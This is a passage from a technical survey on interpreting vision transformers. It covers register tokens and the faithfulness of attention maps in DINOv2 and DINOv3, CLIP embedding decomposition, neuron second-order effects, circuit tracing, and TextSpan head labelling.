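Even in the smaller models, some attention goes to registers, which the map doesn't show. Parodi and colleagues found that registers receive 17.9% of last-layer [CLS] attention in DINOv2-S and 25.6% in DINOv2-B, and 29.1% and 30.6% in the same sizes of DINOv3. *$A^2$* (2026), a paper on why smaller self-supervised ViTs locate objects better than larger ones, found that the larger models' attention maps located objects best well before the last layer. The maps got worse at about the point where most of the attention moved from patches to registers.

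A large attention share doesn't prove that registers matter, because their value vectors could be short or could repeat what the patches supply. Lappe and Giese therefore set all of [CLS]'s attention to registers in the last attention layer to zero, which left an output based on patches. They then zeroed its attention to patches instead, which left an output based on registers. They left the skip connection out of this comparison.

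First they used CKA to compare each restricted output with the normal one. In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched almost perfectly, so the patch integration assumption holds well for those models. The match got much worse as model size increased, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the normal output than the patch-only one was. Results were the same on ImageNet photographs as on COCO.

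The second test was one-shot classification. They trained a classifier on the normal output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and then gave it the restricted outputs for one new image per class. With patches alone, top-5 accuracy was poor in the two larger models. They concluded that the class information doesn't come from the patch features. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the classifier had never been trained on patch-only outputs. Those outputs may contain the class in a form that this classifier can't use, and retraining it on them would show whether they do.

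The CKA result is harder to explain away. If $X_p$ and $X_r$ hold the patch and register contributions for a set of images, the similarities between images are

$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

The attention map helps explain only the first term, which in the giant model arranges the images differently from the full sum.

Lappe and Giese also show one photograph where the giant model's map is clean but the patch contribution has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's total output. This is an extreme case, and they note that not all images show such a large disconnect. A short patch contribution at right angles to the register contribution would have a slightly positive similarity with their sum. The negative value means that the other contributions more than cancelled the patch contribution along its direction. For example, in two dimensions, patches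 adding (1, 0) and registers adding (−1.1, 10) give a total of (−0.1, 10), whose similarity with the patch contribution is −0.01.

These findings are compatible with those of Parodi and colleagues, who could replace the registers with their averages with almost no loss in performance. They tested only small and base models, where Lappe and Giese also found that patches dominate. A constant register contribution shifts every image's representation in much the same way, so it can't explain why the model labels one image a heron and another a crane. In models of these sizes, the map leaves out a fair share of the attention but probably little of what distinguishes one image from another. Nobody has published the same replacement test for the giant model, where it would be most useful.

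### The patches can be right when the map is not

A patch token can contain good evidence about the object even if [CLS] takes little from it in the last layer. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) treated each patch token as if it were the final [CLS] token and computed its score for the correct class. They counted the images in which object patches scored higher on average than background patches.

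| DINOv2 model | Without registers, % | With registers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| Base | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Large | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| Giant | 75.6 | 96.8 |

Registers don't reliably make patch tokens easier to interpret. They helped a lot in the giant model but made things worse in the large one. In the giant model with registers, object patches point to the right class in nearly every image, yet Lappe and Giese found that the last layer builds the [CLS] output mostly from other sources.

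These patches can still affect the answer. DINOv2's official classifier takes the [CLS] token concatenated with the average of all patch tokens, and that average weights every patch equally, regardless of how much attention it received from [CLS]. The attention map doesn't show what patches contribute through this average.

### Removing the registers would not fix the map

Lappe and Giese next compared the lengths of the patch contribution and the skip connection in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the skip connection dominated in the giant model.

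They also compared the [CLS] token after each layer with its final state. In the three smaller models, the similarity stayed low until it jumped at the last layer. In the giant model, it rose gradually, and the token was already very close to its final state one layer before the end. The last layer therefore made only small changes to the token, and its attention map reflects those changes.

Length alone could be misleading, since a long vector that is the same for every image doesn't help tell images apart. But the patch contribution in the larger models was also a poor match for the full output when measured with CKA, which ignores such constants. So a giant model without registers has the same problem in a different place, in addition to its attention artifacts.

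Lappe and Giese suspect that very large models have more capacity than their training task needs. Such a model could finish its image representation early and store it wherever there is room, whether that is in redundant patches, registers or [CLS] itself. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it. Raghu and colleagues found that the skip connection mattered less for [CLS] in the later layers of their ViTs, so the pattern may not extend beyond DINOv2.

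### Should models do without registers?

Lappe and Giese propose building models with no registers and no [CLS] token in the hidden layers. [CLS] would enter only at the end, so it would have to collect all its information from the patches. To stop the model from storing global information in patches instead, they suggest training patches to resemble their neighbours, as SINDER does.

They didn't train such a model, so its accuracy is unknown. As a rough guide, Ghiasi and colleagues' ViT-B/16 lost about 5.6 points when [CLS] joined only at the last layer. A model trained this way from the start would probably lose less, but the larger models, where the problem occurs, may depend more on having [CLS] in the early layers.

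Parodi and colleagues found another possible problem. In DINOv2-S without registers, setting [CLS] to zero after every layer lowered the segmentation score from 70.8% to 33.7%, even though segmentation uses only the patch tokens. With registers, the same change lowered the score by less than one point. The register experiments showed that setting tokens to zero exaggerates such effects, but patches in a model without registers may well rely on having some non-patch token to attend to.

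The benefits of registers, especially for object discovery, are better documented, so giving them up for a more faithful last-layer map seems a poor trade for most users. Anyone who needs the map can use the base model, where Lappe and Giese found no disconnect.

A less drastic way to separate [CLS] from the patch tokens is to keep it in every layer but give it its own weights in some places, as Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) did in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*. They had noticed that the layer normalisation before attention already brings the similarity between [CLS] and patch tokens close to zero. Separate normalisation weights alone raised the average segmentation score of a DINOv2 ViT-L from 64.5% to 65.6%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Adding separate query, key and value projections in early layers increased the segmentation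 gain to as much as 2.2 points, with classification about as accurate as before. These changes improve the patch tokens, but [CLS] keeps its skip connection, so there is no reason to assume that the attention map becomes faithful.

### What the registers hold

If a large model draws on its registers, what they contain matters. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to rebuild photographs from the output of frozen base-size DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders. One version of the decoder received all 256 patch tokens, and the other also received the four registers. They trained each version three times and tested it on 50,000 ImageNet images, using FID to measure how far the statistics of the rebuilt images are from those of real ones and PSNR to measure pixel accuracy.

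| Encoder | Decoder input | FID (lower is better) | PSNR, dB (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Patches | 0.521 | 19.49 |
| DINOv2 | Patches and registers | 0.472 | 19.73 |
| DINOv3 | Patches | 0.467 | 20.30 |
| DINOv3 | Patches and registers | 0.442 | 20.54 |

The gains are modest but consistent, since every run with registers had a lower FID than every run without them. Linear probes on DINOv2 suggest that the registers add information about an image's average colour. A probe explained 57% of the variation in average colour from the full set of patch tokens, and 66% when it was also given the registers. Registers from other images did not produce this gain. The registers made almost no difference for finer spatial patterns. A decoder given only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects.

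Drexlin and colleagues then changed the colours of a photograph and combined the altered version's registers with the original patches. The average colour of the rebuilt image shifted about half as far as it had in the altered photograph. When they kept one scene's patches but gradually replaced its registers with another scene's, brightness moved towards that of the second scene in 19 of 20 trials.

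So registers do contain information about the particular image, even in the base models where Parodi and colleagues could replace them without hurting classification or segmentation. Those tasks evidently don't depend on the exact colour or lighting. The patches also contain some of this information. A small network that predicted the registers from the patches recovered much of their benefit to the decoder, though the real registers still worked better. Drexlin and colleagues point out that their probes measure what is easy to read from the tokens, so the patches may contain more than the probes can extract.

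Attention maps may therefore miss cues that have no single location. A classifier could rely on overall colour or lighting, for example if most photographs of one class were taken at dusk. If [CLS] got that cue from the registers, the map wouldn't highlight any patch. Drexlin and colleagues didn't test whether classifiers do this, and they didn't study the large or giant models.

### How to check a particular model

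1. Find out what the classifier uses. If it uses the average of the patch tokens as well as [CLS], the [CLS] attention map covers only part of the route to the answer.
2. Add up the raw attention that [CLS] gives to patches, to registers and to itself in the last layer, before any plotting software rescales it. Do this for a few hundred images, because the shares can vary widely.
3. In the last attention block, replace the patch contribution with its average over many images and record how much the class scores change. Repeat this for the register contribution and the skip connection. Don't use zeros, which can do damage of their own.
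4. If the patch contribution matters, confirm the map with a deletion test against random patches. If it doesn't matter, ignore the last-layer map and rank patches by the effect of removing them from the input, which also captures what they pass on through earlier layers.

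## How can CLIP's image embedding be split into contributions from heads and patches?

CLIP's image embedding is a sum of vectors, one for every token in every attention head of every layer, plus terms from the MLPs and the starting vector. Each vector lies in the space that images share with text, so a researcher can calculate how much it adds to the match between an image and a sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues worked out this decomposition and used it to study single heads and to make heatmaps. Unlike a last-layer attention map, it includes the value vectors and counts what every layer adds to the skip connection. It does not measure how components influence one another.

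### The derivation

After the last layer, CLIP multiplies the [CLS] token's vector by a learned matrix $P$, which maps it into the shared space. In ViT-L/14, this turns 1,024 numbers into 768. Leaving out layer normalisation and constant bias terms for now, the embedding of image $I$ is

$$M(I) = P\,z^{L}_{\text{CLS}}$$

The final [CLS] vector is the running total in the residual stream, so it equals the starting vector plus the output of every attention block and every MLP. Multiplying a total by $P$ gives the same result as multiplying each term by $P$ and then adding up:

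$$M(I) = P z^0_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{Attn}^l]_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\text{MLP}^l]_{\text{CLS}}$$

That splits the embedding by layer. Each attention term splits further, because the heads of a layer add up and each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens:

$$[\text{Attn}^l]_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that [CLS] gives to token $i$, with $i=0$ for [CLS] itself, and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token as it enters the layer. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ combines the head's value matrix with its block of the output matrix. This separates what the head passes on from the queries and keys, which set the attention weights. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which analyses CLIP without images, merges the two matrices in the same way.

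Putting the last equation into the one before it gives one vector for each token, layer and head:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, so the attention part of one embedding consists of 98,688 such vectors.

If $t$ is the vector of a text, the dot product $t \cdot c_{i,l,h}$ is the amount that token $i$ contributes to the match with that text through head $h$ of layer $l$. Summing these amounts over tokens gives a score for each head, and summing them over layers and heads gives scores for the patches, which form a heatmap. CLIP scales the embedding to length 1 before comparing it with text, but this divides every contribution by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged.

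### A toy example

Suppose a model has two heads, three patches and a two-dimensional shared space, and the text "a photo of a waterbird" has the vector $t = (0.8, 0.6)$. Head 1 gives the bird patch an attention weight of 0.5, and that patch's value is (4, 2) after the output matrix and the projection are applied. The patch's contribution through head 1 is therefore 0.5 × (4, 2) = (2, 1), and its dot product with $t$ is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The table gives the contribution and dot product for every combination of head and patch.

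| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (2, 1): 2.2 | (0, 1): 0.6 | (2, 2): 2.8 |
| Water | (1, 0): 0.8 | (2, 1): 2.2 | (3, 1): 3.0 |
| Sky | (0, −1): −0.6 | (−1, 0): −0.8 | (−1, −1): −1.4 |
| All patches | (3, 0): 2.4 | (1, 2): 2.0 | (4, 2): 4.4 |

The bottom row contains the head scores, 2.4 and 2.0. The last column contains the heatmap, 2.8, 3.0 and −1.4. Each adds up to 4.4, which is also the dot product of the text embedding with the whole image embedding (4, 2).

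In this example, the water adds slightly more to the match than the bird does, and most of the water's contribution comes through head 2. Neither the head scores nor the heatmap alone would show this link between the water and head 2. The sky lowers the match, which an attention map could not show.

### How the decomposition handles layer normalisation

The equations so far skip a step, since CLIP normalises the final [CLS] vector before multiplying it by $P$. With $x$ for that vector, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of its entries, and $g$ and $b$ for the learned gain and bias, the normalisation is

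$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{g}{\sigma}\odot x + \Big(b - \frac{\mu g}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The value of $\sigma$ depends on all the entries of $x$, and therefore on every component at once. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treat them as constants, which makes the normalization a rescaling plus a shift. They fold the factor $g/\sigma$ into $P$ and divide the shift equally among all the terms $c_{i,l,h}$. The contributions still add up to the true embedding of that image.

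The equal division is only a convention. It has little effect on a heatmap because it adds the same amount to every patch, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Fixing $\sigma$ matters more when a researcher wants to estimate the effect of removing a component. Removing a head would change $x$, so the model would compute a new $\sigma$ and all the other contributions would grow or shrink. In language models, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this change of scale makes up for about 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. The problem is probably smaller for classification with CLIP, because a factor common to all contributions cancels out when CLIP scales the embedding to length 1, and only their size relative to the constant $b$ changes.

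The normalisation at the start of each layer needs no such approximation, because the formula for $c_{i,l,h}$ uses the normalised token in place of $z_i^{l-1}$. The attention weights, though, are also recorded values, and those of [CLS] would change if someone painted over the bird. A contribution of 2.2 from the bird patch therefore doesn't mean that the match would fall by 2.2 without the bird.

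### Which layers contribute directly

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to test which terms of the sum matter for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Replacing the direct effects of all MLPs with their means lowered the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 only slightly, from 75.25% to 74.12%.

They then did the same to the attention layers, starting with the first and adding one layer at a time. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply. So nearly all the direct effect in ViT-L/14 comes from the 64 heads in those layers, out of 384 in total, and the rest of their study focuses on them.

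Averaging out what [CLS] contributes by attending to itself lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy to 74.38%, and averaging out the MLPs as well lowered it to 73.87%. The image-specific part of the embedding therefore comes almost entirely from what late heads collect from the patch tokens. In the giant DINOv2 model, by contrast, the patches supplied little of what distinguished images in the last layer.

Not all ViTs show this concentration in a few late layers. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) automated the decomposition so that it works for other designs. Their program starts at the final representation and goes backward through the recorded computation, splitting every sum into its terms, until it reaches a non-linear step. They then replaced the direct contributions of whole layers with their averages, beginning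 with the last layer.

Removing the last few layers of CLIP and DINOv2 reduced their ImageNet accuracy to zero. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were all trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were removed. MaxViT lost almost no accuracy when its last four layers were removed. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet store useful features redundantly across layers. DINO was trained without labels, so labels can't be the cause.

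CLIP models that use a ResNet instead of a ViT can only be partly decomposed. A ResNet applies a non-linear function after every skip connection, so its early layers don't simply add to the output. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore decomposes only the last convolutional block and the attention layer that follows it.

### Heatmaps for a sentence

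Gandelsman and colleagues make a heatmap for a text by summing each patch's contributions over all layers and heads, then taking the dot product of each sum with the text vector. For class names, they also subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes. Because dot products are linear, this is the same as subtracting the average class text vector from the class's text vector before taking the dot product. The subtraction removes whatever a patch adds equally to every class's score, which can't affect the choice between classes.

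Subtracting one text's heatmap from another's shows which patches make the image match one text better than the other. In the toy example, suppose the text "a photo of a landbird" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The bird patch, with a total contribution of (2, 2), scores 2.8 for both texts, so it doesn't affect which one matches better. The water patch scores 3.0 for "waterbird" and 2.6 for "landbird", so the image matches "waterbird" better because of the water.

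A heatmap can also show how much each patch adds to a single head's contribution. For a photograph of Paris, one head in the second-to-last layer contributed strongly in the direction of "Photo taken in Paris, France", a sentence chosen by TextSpan, an algorithm for labelling heads. That contribution came from patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

They evaluated the heatmaps on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet images with object outlines. They applied a threshold to turn each heatmap into a mask, then compared the mask with the outline. In the table, mIoU is the overlap divided by the union, averaged over object and background, and mAP is calculated from the heatmap before the threshold is applied. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

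| Method | Pixels correct | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 |
| Rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2020 method) | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Decomposition | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

The fairest comparison is with Grad-CAM and with Chefer and colleagues' method, because raw attention and rollout don't depend on the class.

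*TraceCLIP* tested a similar idea on COCO photographs, which often contain several objects. Using only each patch's contribution in the last layer, it checked whether the patch that best matched an object's name lay inside that object's box. It also averaged the vectors inside each box and checked whether the average matched the right name out of all categories.

| Vector for each patch | Best patch in box, %: ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Right name for box, %: ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
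|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 19.9 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Value vector, without attention weight | 21.8 | 26.4 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Contribution to [CLS] | 65.7 | 68.9 | 43.1 | 47.1 |

The final patch tokens do badly partly because CLIP's training never compares them with text. *TraceCLIP* also shows that the last attention block produces useful local information for the patch tokens, but this information becomes hard to read once it is added to the vector from the skip connection. In ViT-B/16, the block's output alone gave the right name for 35.7% of boxes, compared with 15.1% after the addition. The contributions to [CLS] avoid this mixing.

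The value vectors also do much worse without their attention weights, so the weights evidently help select the right content. But high attention alone doesn't produce a bright spot in the heatmap. This may partly explain why the heatmaps work in OpenCLIP despite its high-norm tokens, which its value projection appears to filter out.

### Why a good mask is limited evidence

These results show that the patches whose contributions match a class name usually lie on the object. As with other methods, agreement with a mask is evidence that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful. A faithful map scores badly if the model uses the background or, as *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) points out, only part of the object, such as an animal's face. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which proposes a gradient-based heatmap for CLIP, therefore measures faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests rather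 than localisation.

An experiment on brain scans shows how much localization and faithfulness can differ. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN to distinguish three types of tumour, and a second version with an extra objective that keeps its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the share of maps whose highest point fell on the tumour rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of the map's total weight on the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

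The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test gave 0.57 for both versions. Earlier work had also found that parts of these scans outside the tumour can reveal its type, so a map that closely matches the tumour could easily miss what the classifier uses. The study used only one CNN and one random seed, but the same caution applies to any explanation method evaluated against masks.

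The values in CLIP's decomposition add up to the model's real similarity score, an advantage over the other methods in the segmentation table. They therefore show accurately which tokens the information came from when [CLS] collected it. But as Balasubramanian and colleagues note, the token in a contribution is an input to that head, not a patch of the original image, so the mixing of tokens in earlier layers affects these heatmaps as it does attention maps. Deleting the highest-scoring patches would test whether this matters for a given image.

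### What a small direct effect does not show

Later layers still received the MLPs' true outputs during the ablation, so the result doesn't show that CLIP hardly needs its MLPs. The final sum also omits most of what an MLP does. In ViT-L/14, each MLP updates 257 tokens, but the equation for the embedding includes only the update to [CLS], so the updates to the 256 patch tokens have no direct effect on the embedding.

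Suppose an MLP in layer 15 writes "feathers" into a patch token, and a head in layer 22 turns that into a contribution towards "bird". The decomposition attributes this contribution entirely to the head, even though the head could not have made it without the MLP.

In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, for example, replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages lowered accuracy by only about three points. Switching off a handful of register neurons in those MLPs lowered it by nearly 16, because later layers then lacked their attention sinks.

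*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something similar in a ViT trained to count objects. Replacing the token of an empty patch in a one-object image with the token of an object from another image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, but only when done in an early layer. The early patch tokens thus determined the answer, but only through their effect on later layers.

To measure a component's whole influence, researchers run the model on an image but replace that component's output with what it would have been for a different input. All later layers then respond to the change. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) writes the result as

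$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output, $a$ the image, $a'$ the other input and $M$ the component. NIE stands for natural indirect effect, "indirect" because it is the part of the image's influence on the output that passes through $M$. It includes what $M$ adds to the output itself as well as what it does through later layers.

This measure can make a component that matters in normal operation appear unimportant, because the rest of the network may compensate when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer often partly compensates, even in models trained without randomly switching off units.

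### Second-order effects of neurons

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, looked for a measure between these two. They followed one kind of indirect path, which runs from an MLP neuron into a token, through a later attention head to [CLS], and then directly to the output.

If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i^{l,n}$ on token $i$, it adds $p_i^{l,n}w^{l,n}$ to that token, where $w^{l,n}$ is the fixed direction the neuron writes to. Every later head passes part of this on to [CLS]. Leaving out layer normalisation, which they handle much as before, the total is

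$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image and the second only on the model's weights. Suppose a neuron has activations of 3, 0 and 1 on three patches, and a later head gives those patches attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The first bracket is 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the neuron adds 0.7 times a fixed vector to the embedding through this head. The second patch receives the most attention but adds nothing, because the neuron isn't active there.

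Gandelsman and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, and computed averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. Replacing a whole layer's second-order effects with their averages hurt classification most in layers 8 to 10. The attention layers with the largest direct effects are layers 9 to 11, so the important neurons are just before the heads that pass their output on. In ViT-L/14, the effects were smaller and spread over more layers.

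The table compares the two ways of measuring the neurons in layer 9. The last column shows how much of a neuron's varying effect lies along a single direction.

| Effect averaged out | ImageNet accuracy afterwards, % | Variance along one direction, % |
|---|---|---|
| Whole influence, with later layers responding | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Second-order effect | 29.6 | 48.2 |

Removing part of the neurons' effect did more damage than removing all of it, which Gandelsman and colleagues attribute to self-repair. When they changed the neurons themselves, later layers compensated. In the second-order calculation, those layers had already run with the neurons intact, so they couldn't compensate. The figure of 29.6% therefore measures how much of the embedding normally travels along these paths, not how the model would perform without the neurons.

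Each neuron had a substantial second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and averaging out its effect on the rest hardly changed accuracy. Replacing each neuron's effect with its component along one direction also barely reduced accuracy. In layer 9, this direction accounts for only about half of the variance, so the other half evidently matters little for telling ImageNet classes apart.

A neuron's main direction lies in the shared image-text space, so a sum of text vectors can approximate it. With 128 texts per neuron, classification accuracy came close to the original. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as one whose texts included both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

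They used these mixtures to construct misleading images. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they picked the 100 neurons that best separate the two classes, collected the words those neurons shared with the wrong class, and had an image generator combine those words with the right class in a scene. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures for dog and deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons and 6.3 when they came from the neurons' whole influence. The rate was only 5 to 8 in 100 for four other pairs, but always higher than with the alternatives. The neuron descriptions therefore have some predictive value for images the researchers hadn't used to find them.

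The neurons also produce heatmaps. Averaging the activations of the 200 neurons closest to a class name gave an mIoU of 59.0% on ImageNet-segmentation, slightly above the 58.1% of the earlier decomposition on the same model. Raw attention scored 49.8% and Chefer and colleagues' method 49.1%. Those two ranked in the opposite order in the 2023 comparison, so the order of methods with similar scores depends on the model.

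Second-order effects capture a neuron's influence through the value vectors but not through the queries and keys, so they miss neurons that work by changing the attention weights, as the register neurons do. They also leave out paths from one MLP to another. Computing them is slow for larger models. The ablations for ViT-L/14, for example, took five days on one GPU.

### Following a neuron through a single head

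A neuron's second-order effect is the sum of its contributions through many heads, and each head maps the neuron's output to a different direction. Bu and Gandelsman separated these contributions in a ResNet-based CLIP model by treating each pair of a neuron in the last block and a head in the final attention layer as its own unit.

Replacing each neuron-head combination's contribution with its component along one direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%. This follows from the formula, in which each combination always writes a multiple of one fixed vector. For whole neurons, whose contributions are summed over heads, accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and reached only 70.0% with four. Summing over heads therefore combines several directions.

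The combinations were also sparse, since keeping the most important 20% and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about five points. Some had a narrower meaning than their neuron. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its combination with a particular head responded mostly to butterflies on clothing. But many combinations still mixed unrelated concepts.

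### Tracing whole circuits

A more complete approach traces all the connections that a task depends on, however many layers they span. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this for a supervised ViT-B and for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. They treated heads and MLPs as nodes in a network and the paths between them in the residual stream as connections. For each class, they used photographs of the object and copies in which software had painted over it.

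The method replaces the signal in each connection, one at a time, with the signal from the painted-over copy. If the class score hardly changes, the method keeps the replacement and drops the connection from the circuit. In the supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognised their class almost perfectly. The best gradient-based shortcut needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

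Early layers can matter a great deal even if their direct effects are close to zero. Żukowska and colleagues traced the circuit through which words written on a picture mislead OpenCLIP, then weakened the signal along its connections. With large writing, the share of pictures that CLIP assigned to the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Changing connections in the early layers was enough to make the writing less misleading, but changing random sets of connections of the same size didn't have this effect.

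The method can't detect when the model relies on background cues, such as water to recognise a waterbird. A photograph and its painted-over copy have the same background, so connections that carry only those cues make no difference and drop out of the class circuit. When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, two circuits shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They attribute this variation to redundancy in the model, which would mean that each circuit is one of several sufficient routes to the answer.

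## How are attention heads labelled with text, and how reliable are the labels?

Each attention head's contribution to CLIP's image embedding lies in the space shared with text, so researchers can search for sentences that describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, using an algorithm called TextSpan. The lists for some heads consistently described colours or places, while others had no common theme. Even a consistent list only shows which sentences fit the way a head's output varies across images. To learn how the head affects the model's answers, researchers have to intervene on it.

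### How TextSpan works

TextSpan starts from two sets of vectors. One contains a head's outputs $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for $K$ images. The other contains the text vectors of a pool of candidate descriptions, projected onto the space that the head's outputs span. Each round has three steps:

1. For every description $r$, compute the dot product $r \cdot c_k$ for each image and take the variance of these numbers.
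2. Add the description with the highest variance to the head's list.
3. Remove that description's direction from all the head's outputs, and from all the text vectors in the same way:

$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{c_k\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

The aim is a list $\mathcal{T}$ that explains as much as possible of the variance in the head's output:

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\big\rVert^2$$

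This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, except that every direction must come from a sentence in the pool. No formula gives the best list, so TextSpan picks one sentence at a time.

Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool has three descriptions.

| Description | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
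|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | (1, 0) | 9.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "Sunset" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "Dark" | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |

"Red" wins the first round. Removing its direction turns the outputs into (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). "Sunset" was a close second, but most of the variance it explained was along the "red" direction, so "dark" wins the second round. The list "red, dark" now explains all the variance, but in two dimensions any two descriptions with different directions would do so.

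To build the real pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general descriptions of images. They then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters, and collected 3,498 sentences in total.

They checked the lists by replacing each head's output with its projection onto that head's descriptions, and replacing everything else in the embedding with averages. With 60 descriptions per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the original model. They repeated the test with the 3,498 most common English words and with 3,498 random vectors. ChatGPT's sentences gave higher accuracy than the words or the vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

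The 72.77% is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. Value vectors in this model have 64 entries, so a head's outputs fill only about 64 of the 768 dimensions of the shared space. Sixty descriptions cover nearly all of those dimensions whatever the sentences mean, just as two descriptions did in the example. The comparison with words and random vectors is better evidence, because the sentences fit the heads' outputs better than arbitrary directions do. But it tests the whole list, so it can't show that any one sentence correctly names what a head responds to.

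### Labels and retrieval

Gandelsman and colleagues read each head's list and labelled the head if they saw a theme. The table shows three of the top five descriptions for each of four heads. L22.H11 means head 11 in layer 22, counting from 0, so the last of the 24 layers is L23.

| Head | Label | Some of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
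| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |
| L22.H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" |
| L21.H11 | Locations | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |

A head with a clear theme can search for images that are alike in one respect. Instead of comparing whole embeddings, the researcher compares only what head $h$ contributes to each of two images:

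$$s_h(I, I') = c_h(I)\cdot c_h(I')$$

For one photograph, a colour head returned other images of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned images with two objects. Gandelsman and colleagues also chose three heads at random and retrieved the images that best matched each head's top descriptions. Most of the images fitted the text.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) builds these searches into a tool called CLIP-InterpreT, which covers six CLIP models. Users can upload an image and find similar images through one head or through all heads with the same label. They can also use one head to find images that match a text or to draw a heatmap for a text, and they can contrast the heatmaps of two texts. Given a picture of pandas, a colour head in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 returned images with similar colours, and an animal head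 returned images of animals.

Such results are easy to over-interpret because they show only the top-ranked images, which often share more than one property. If a search with a photograph of a panda returns other black-and-white animals, the head could be responding to the colours, the fur or both.

### Why a label can be wrong

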